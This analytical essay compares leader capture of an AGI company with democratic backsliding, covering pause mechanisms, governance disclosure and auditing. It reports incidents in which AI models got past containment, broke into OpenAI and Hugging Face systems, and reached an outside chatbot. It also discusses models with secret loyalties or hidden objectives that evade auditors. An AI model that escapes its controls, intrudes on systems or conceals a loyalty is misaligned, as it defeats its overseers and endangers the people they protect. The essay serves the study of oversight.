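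But OpenAI's monitors look for unauthorised behaviour by models, and a model that carries out a chief executive's improper order may be doing what its instructions allow. The auditor would also need the project's records and an AI good enough to interpret them, and the chief executive might control access to both.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's recent record is the best evidence that some checks can act fast. In July 2026, one of its unreleased research models got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet during a cybersecurity test. It broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) dates the start of OpenAI's response to 5 July, a day after an internal service became unstable. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its infrastructure,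 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August its largest planned run was still on hold. These measures caused delays but did not stop OpenAI's research. On 7 August the company tightened security around its Astra models because early evidence suggested they might have "critical" hacking ability, the top level in its safety rules. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. Researchers used the machines for other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. An overseer who wins a pause on one model may therefore gain less time than it seems.

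On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the run. In August OpenAI had said that for its most urgent alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a problem within 30 minutes. After the incident, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added safeguards.

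It also built OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output. The output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to halt a job or a failure of Control Room itself. The system works through the shared infrastructure, so researchers do not have to build a stop function into each program.

The 35 seconds cover only the time it takes to act. In September, noticing the problem took up to 15 minutes and deciding what to do took more than two hours, even though one agent had plainly done something it should not have. A board would probably need much longer to decide whether several lawful changes add up to capture.

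### Who holds the switch

OpenAI's own people decide when to use it. Under *Managing frontier AI risk*, the November document that sets out these safeguards, an internal Safety Advisory Group helps review decisions, and a committee of the foundation's board oversees them. Under the 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI has since been rewriting, the group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership can approve or reject its advice.

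A company's leaders can use such a system to stop a model that disobeys them, but other people can use it to check those leaders only if they can order a halt too. Otherwise it could help with capture, because a leader who controlled every research job from one place could stop the safety team's experiments as easily as a dangerous training run. If the foundation's committee could order a halt itself, and the engineers obeyed, the committee would have a much quicker check on the chief executive than a board vote.

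The pauses were also voluntary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

Requiring approval in advance avoids much of the race against time, because a slow reviewer then delays the leader. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The same principle could apply to changes in who may give a model orders or who appoints the safety committee. However, impatient managers will press for quick approval, and a leader who chooses the reviewers can get it.

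### Fast erosion and permanent erosion

Fast erosion of checks need not be permanent. OpenAI's staff and investors reversed Altman's dismissal in five days, and a leader's sudden moves against a safety committee might fail as quickly. But slow erosion can become permanent if the project's technical lead over its rivals grows in the meantime.

Overseers therefore have until the leader takes the last step or the project gains a decisive advantage over the government, whichever comes first. In the slower example, they had 24 months after the fourth step. If the project would be able to defy the government within nine months, they would have only those nine months.

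The evidence on AI research supports the prediction of faster erosion better than the prediction that a lead will make the erosion irreversible. Faster research does not give a project a growing lead if its rivals speed up too. Suppose two companies start level and one begins improving at 1.9 times the old rate. After a year, it is ahead by about 11 months of progress at the old rate if the other has not sped up, but the two are still level if the other has sped up equally. On nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI took the lead after its jump in 2024, and Anthropic caught up after its own jump.

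A feedback loop would change this, even if every company went through it. In the example where doublings of efficiency took 12 months, then 9, then about 7, a rival following the same path six months behind would trail by half a doubling after the first year. By the time the leading company completed its third doubling, the rival would be almost a whole doubling behind, without having slowed down. Research speed alone does not determine whether such a lead would be enough to defy a government.

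When checks erode quickly, overseers can meet more often or require approval in advance. Neither will help once the project can ignore the overseers, so their approval would have to cover the training runs that could give it enough of a lead to do so.

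## Is capture of a project harder to see than backsliding in a state?

Overseers can respond only to steps they notice. Backsliding can be hard to notice even in a state, where parliaments publish their laws and election results are public. Political scientists have studied that public record for years and still disagree about whether democracy has recently declined across the world.

### A dispute over public evidence

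Most claims of a global decline in democracy rest on experts' scores. V-Dem asks specialists on each country to rate, for example, whether an election was free and fair on a five-point scale. Five to ten specialists usually answer each question, and their ratings differ by almost a full point on average.

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng looked for the same decline in facts that any qualified expert with the right information would agree on, and found little sign of it. Ruling parties were losing elections about as often as in the late 1990s, and winners' vote shares had, if anything, fallen. Constitutional limits on leaders had stayed the same or tightened slightly since the end of the Cold War, and leaders were evading term limits no more often than before. Governments had jailed more journalists since the early 2000s, but fewer journalists had died because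 of their work.

Little and Meng offered two explanations. Experts may have become stricter over time as they read more news about backsliding. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for experts who are always harsher than their colleagues, but it assumes each expert's standards stay the same. Alternatively, leaders may have switched to subtler methods that do not show up in countable facts. Little and Meng think bias explains at least part of the gap, and that anyone who believes in a large hidden decline should have to produce evidence for it.

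Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, members of the V-Dem team, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that today's leaders mostly weaken courts, the press and civil liberties while leaving elections in place, so an index built largely from election results will miss much of what they do. Among the more democratic countries, the correlation between Little and Meng's index and V-Dem's was only 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. V-Dem's scores show no clear trend from one year to the next, but over the decade from 2012 to 2022 they fell clearly in 32 countries and rose clearly in 11. Knutsen and colleagues concede that if all of a country's experts became stricter in the same years, their model probably could not correct for it.

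The following year, some of the same researchers tested the experts themselves. In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 experts, 88 per cent of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide. Half answered a question about the world before rating the trend in their own country, to see whether gloom about the world would affect their ratings. On a scale from 0 (large decline) to 1 (large improvement), this group rated their own countries 0.31 on average and the others rated theirs 0.35, a difference that could easily be chance. The same question did lower ratings of how local restaurants had changed, from 0.71 to 0.63. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep general pessimism from affecting their judgement of the subject they know best. The result is reassuring but limited, because one survey question is a much weaker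 influence than ten years of alarming headlines.

Both sides of the debate over measuring backsliding agree on a good deal. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) used countable facts to predict the scores in three well-known indices, and found a decline that began later and was smaller than some of those indices had indicated. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng point out that none of their critics disputes that electoral competition has been stable, and accept that both of their explanations may be partly true. Nobody in the debate denies that Hungary backslid, but they still want to know why leaders who weaken people's rights do not stay in power longer. One answer they consider is that voters punish such leaders, as Hungarian voters eventually did.

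Both methods would work less well on an AGI project than on a state. Little and Meng's most useful indicator is whether incumbents lose elections, but successful chief executives normally stay for many years, so a long tenure would not be evidence of capture. V-Dem can draw on about 4,200 experts, most of them citizens or residents of the countries they rate. The people who know an AI company that well mostly work for it and have promised to keep its secrets. A guide by the academic consortium Democratic Erosion (2025) describes a third method, recording individual events instead of scoring whole countries. Outsiders would have to rely mainly on this method, and could record only the events they heard about.

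### What outsiders can read

Hungary's government drafted its constitution in private, but it had to publish the text before people could follow it. A company can put many of its rules into effect without showing them to outsiders. The table compares what the public would normally learn about a state with what it would normally learn about an American company, before and after the company lists its shares.

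| Event | State | Private company | Listed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the basic rules | The government publishes the new law | The state of incorporation holds the charter, but bylaws and side agreements can stay private | The company must report changes to its charter or bylaws, usually within four business days |
| New member of a high court or board | The appointment is public | The company decides whether to announce it | The company must report it, usually within four business days |
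| New head of an audit office or safety team | The appointment is usually public | The company decides whether to announce it | The company usually decides whether to announce it |
| Change in who may use an unreleased AI model | No close equivalent | Outsiders rarely learn of it | Outsiders rarely learn of it |

Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust publicly in 2023, but for three years it did not publish the agreement that governs the trust. The post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* examined the public descriptions and argued that they did not make clear how stockholders could override the trust. It also argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

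In early October 2026, outsiders still had to guess at the trust's powers. loops found that Anthropic's charter mentioned an unpublished "Voting Agreement", which the trust had apparently joined and which might have restricted its choice of directors. An earlier charter had required special approval for decisions listed in another confidential document. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) carried a Wall Street Journal article reporting that the trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. Four days later, Anthropic filed the Voting Agreement with its prospectus.

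Private companies often keep such agreements confidential, and nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding an attempt at capture. But for three years the public could not tell who could remove the main check on the company's leaders, or whether that had changed. In Hungary, anyone could read the clause that protected the old constitution and see parliament repeal it. Unless Anthropic publishes the earlier versions of its agreement, outsiders cannot tell whether the trust had become stronger or weaker before the agreement became public.

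How a company uses its own AI is harder still to see. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, examines "internal deployment", making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. It quotes the International AI Safety Report's judgement that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". Stix, Pistillo and colleagues expect the most capable systems to be used first inside the companies that build them, and some never to be released, because a company whose AI speeds up its own research may gain more by keeping that AI from competitors than by selling it. The internal version may have fewer safeguards than the one customers use, and selected people may have privileged access to it.

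Stix and colleagues warn that internal use of AI could allow somebody to accumulate power undetected and eventually threaten democratic institutions. They reviewed more than twenty laws and proposals from the United States and the European Union, and concluded that most define "deploy" broadly enough to be read as covering internal use; a company's lawyers could read them differently.

Companies have revealed more since the primer came out in April 2025. OpenAI, for example, now publishes estimates of how much of its research its agents do. But those estimates would be the same whether the agents took orders from the whole research staff or from one person.

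Stix and colleagues recommend that companies write down who may use their internal systems and for what, create two bodies to supervise this use, and share key information with cleared staff and government agencies. These measures would help an honest company notice a problem. But if the company's leader were the problem, the leader could choose the members of both bodies and decide what the agencies received. Their primer addresses companies because of its limited scope, and leaves open whether governments should require these measures.

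### What companies have to reveal

In some respects a listed company is more open than a government. Its prospectus must describe who controls the company and the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. If the prospectus contains a material falsehood, investors can sue the company and the directors who signed it. Voters cannot sue a party for leaving its plans for the courts out of its manifesto, and Fidesz did not have to tell them in 2010 that it intended to replace the constitution.

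Anthropic's filing shows how much disclosure can reveal. Rijo counted 33 exhibits, including two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to two charities. He also found that employees lose their special voting stock if they go to work for a competitor. The founders need the employees' votes to overrule the trust, and critics who leave for a rival lose their say. On the day of the filing, Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) put the founders' power first in their headline, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*.

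However, companies write these documents for investors. They may black out terms they treat as confidential and consider immaterial, and Anthropic withheld the revenue targets that Google can attach to its funding. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, complained that it mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly and made the company sound as ordinary as possible. A company would probably not report a change in who may use its strongest model unless it decided that investors would care.

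Some people also make money by finding trouble at companies. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have exposed frauds that regulators missed, and the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. But these people look for news that would lower the share price, so they would gain little from exposing a leader who sidelined a safety committee and thereby released a profitable model sooner.

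Lawsuits can uncover more, as the testimony in Oakland did. Delaware also lets shareholders inspect some of a company's records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. The 2025 law that made deals with controlling shareholders easier also narrowed this right, mostly to formal documents such as board minutes and papers sent to directors. Matters that a leader settles in private conversations and never takes to the board will not appear in those documents.

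Laws written for AI fill part of the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they have assessed catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. The summary requirement is one of the few rules anywhere that covers unreleased models. The public cannot demand to see these summaries, because the Act exempts them from the state's public records law.

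The Act also defines catastrophic risk by its results, such as more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and by a short list of causes. These include help with making weapons, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model that escapes its developer's control. The list would not cover a model that openly obeyed the chief executive and nobody else until someone used it to do such harm.

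The Act's protection for whistleblowers has similar limits. It covers employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. A company lawyer who noticed that somebody had rewritten the trust agreement would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a breach of the law. But most steps towards capture are legal, so there may be no breach to report.

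The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect AI workers who report that their employer has failed to deal with a substantial danger to public safety or national security, even if the employer has broken no law. Congress was still deadlocked over AI legislation in the autumn of 2026.

### False alarms and missed captures

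Little and Meng disagree with Knutsen and colleagues, of the V-Dem team, partly about which mistake is worse. Little and Meng worry that experts see a democratic decline where there is none, while Knutsen and colleagues worry that counting elections would miss a real one. People watching an AI company could make either mistake, by reading a routine reorganisation as an attempt at capture or by dismissing a real attempt as routine.

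Suppose a watchdog reviews 200 changes to AI companies' safety teams, and two of them are part of an attempt at capture. If it flags 90 per cent of the changes that are part of an attempt and 10 per cent of the ordinary ones, it will raise about 22 alarms, about 20 of them false. Companies would soon stop listening. The watchdog could demand stronger evidence and flag only 1 per cent of ordinary changes, which would cut the false alarms to about two. But if it then caught only 30 per cent of the real cases, it would have an almost even chance of missing both.

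A watchdog reviewing 200 changes to constitutional courts would have an easier job than one monitoring an AGI project, because governments rarely add judges or shorten their terms for convenience. If about two of the changes were real attempts at capture and only 1 per cent of the ordinary ones looked suspicious, the watchdog could flag 90 per cent of the real cases and about half of its alarms would be justified. These figures are invented, but they show that the reliability of an alarm depends on how often innocent changes look suspicious.

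Capture is harder to distinguish from legitimate change in an AI company than backsliding is in a state, because companies have no agreed baseline. A country has a constitution, decades of practice, and other democracies for comparison, so critics could say exactly what Hungary's government had changed and why it was unusual. Nobody has established how many auditors an AI company should have, what they should be able to inspect, or whether the chief executive should choose the chair of the safety committee. Without such norms, a suspicious observer can object to almost any change, and a leader can give a respectable reason for it.

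The empty seat on Anthropic's board was almost certainly not a sign of capture. But at another company, a leader might persuade trustees to delay an appointment to keep a tie-breaking vote, and that vacancy would look the same from outside. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would need to know who had talked to the trustees and which candidates they had considered.

More suspicion would catch more captures but also raise more false alarms, and more patience would do the reverse. Better information would reduce both mistakes, so a company's refusal to explain a change may be more informative than the change itself, although companies also have honest reasons to keep secrets. Specific promises, such as OpenAI's promise to give Delaware's attorney general advance notice, also help because officials can at least recognise when a company breaks one.

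### Secret loyalty

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve an institution while covertly serving someone else. States have dealt with spies and with officials who secretly belonged to a faction, but these cases are only loosely similar. A disloyal official has to keep the secret for years, may have doubts, and can betray the others if caught. Thousands of copies of a secretly loyal model could work in many departments at once, without meetings that anyone could observe or members who might confess.

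A secret loyalty also leaves the other checks in place. The board, the safety committee and the auditors may all be doing their jobs well, so someone looking for a check that the leader had weakened, as in backsliding, would not find one. Lawyers could see whom Hungary's packed Constitutional Court favoured by reading its rulings, but a secretly loyal model could give everyone honest and useful answers until whoever it served needed something else.

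Detection might come late mainly because auditors would have to guess which situation triggers an AI's disloyal behaviour, while the person who planted the loyalty would know which tests the company normally runs. If the company's own AI does most of the testing and has a hidden loyalty, it could conceal the same loyalty in its successor. Forethought's story of Dr Reeves depends on one act of tampering affecting every later system in this way.

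Researchers have tested whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective, though not one as dangerous as loyalty to a would-be ruler. In 2025 a group led from Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective that it would not disclose, then asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth team could only send the model questions, much as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

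The result is encouraging for well-equipped inspectors, but the teams knew they were in an exercise, and whoever planted the objective was not trying to erase the evidence, whereas a leader planting a secret loyalty would be. The fourth team's failure also matters for outside oversight, because regulators and hired auditors often see a model much as customers do. If management withdraws auditors' access to the training data, they may lose what they need to find a secret loyalty.

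In one respect a disloyal model is easier to investigate than a disloyal official. Inspectors could test a copy of the model in ten thousand invented emergencies and compare its answers, which they cannot do with an official, and could study its internal activity while it answered. With full access and tools that the project's leader did not control, they might learn more about the model's loyalties than any vetting agency can learn about a general's. At present, though, the company decides how much access they get.

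### Fewer signs where they matter most

Whether capture is harder to see depends on what the leader is taking over. Formal control of a listed company leaves plenty of signs, although in contracts and securities filings rather than laws. Anyone can look up Musk's share of the votes at SpaceX, whereas reporters took years to establish which of Orbán's friends owned which newspapers.

Changes in practical control of a project leave far fewer signs than changes in formal control. Practical control consists of who can give orders to the strongest models, who can inspect them, and whom the models will obey in a crisis. A leader could change all of this without amending a bylaw. A company's staff would be the most likely to notice, so outsiders will hear less as AI replaces staff. A private company reveals less than a listed one, and a secret government project might reveal the least, because it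 would have no investors and could classify its records.

The information needed to detect a capture would often exist, because a company's computers can record who used a model, what they asked it to do and who changed its instructions. These records can be more detailed than any ministry's records of its officials' conversations. An inspector who had them could follow a leader's steps more closely than Hungarians could follow Orbán's. But the leader could alter or delete the records, so the inspector would need a copy that the project could not change.
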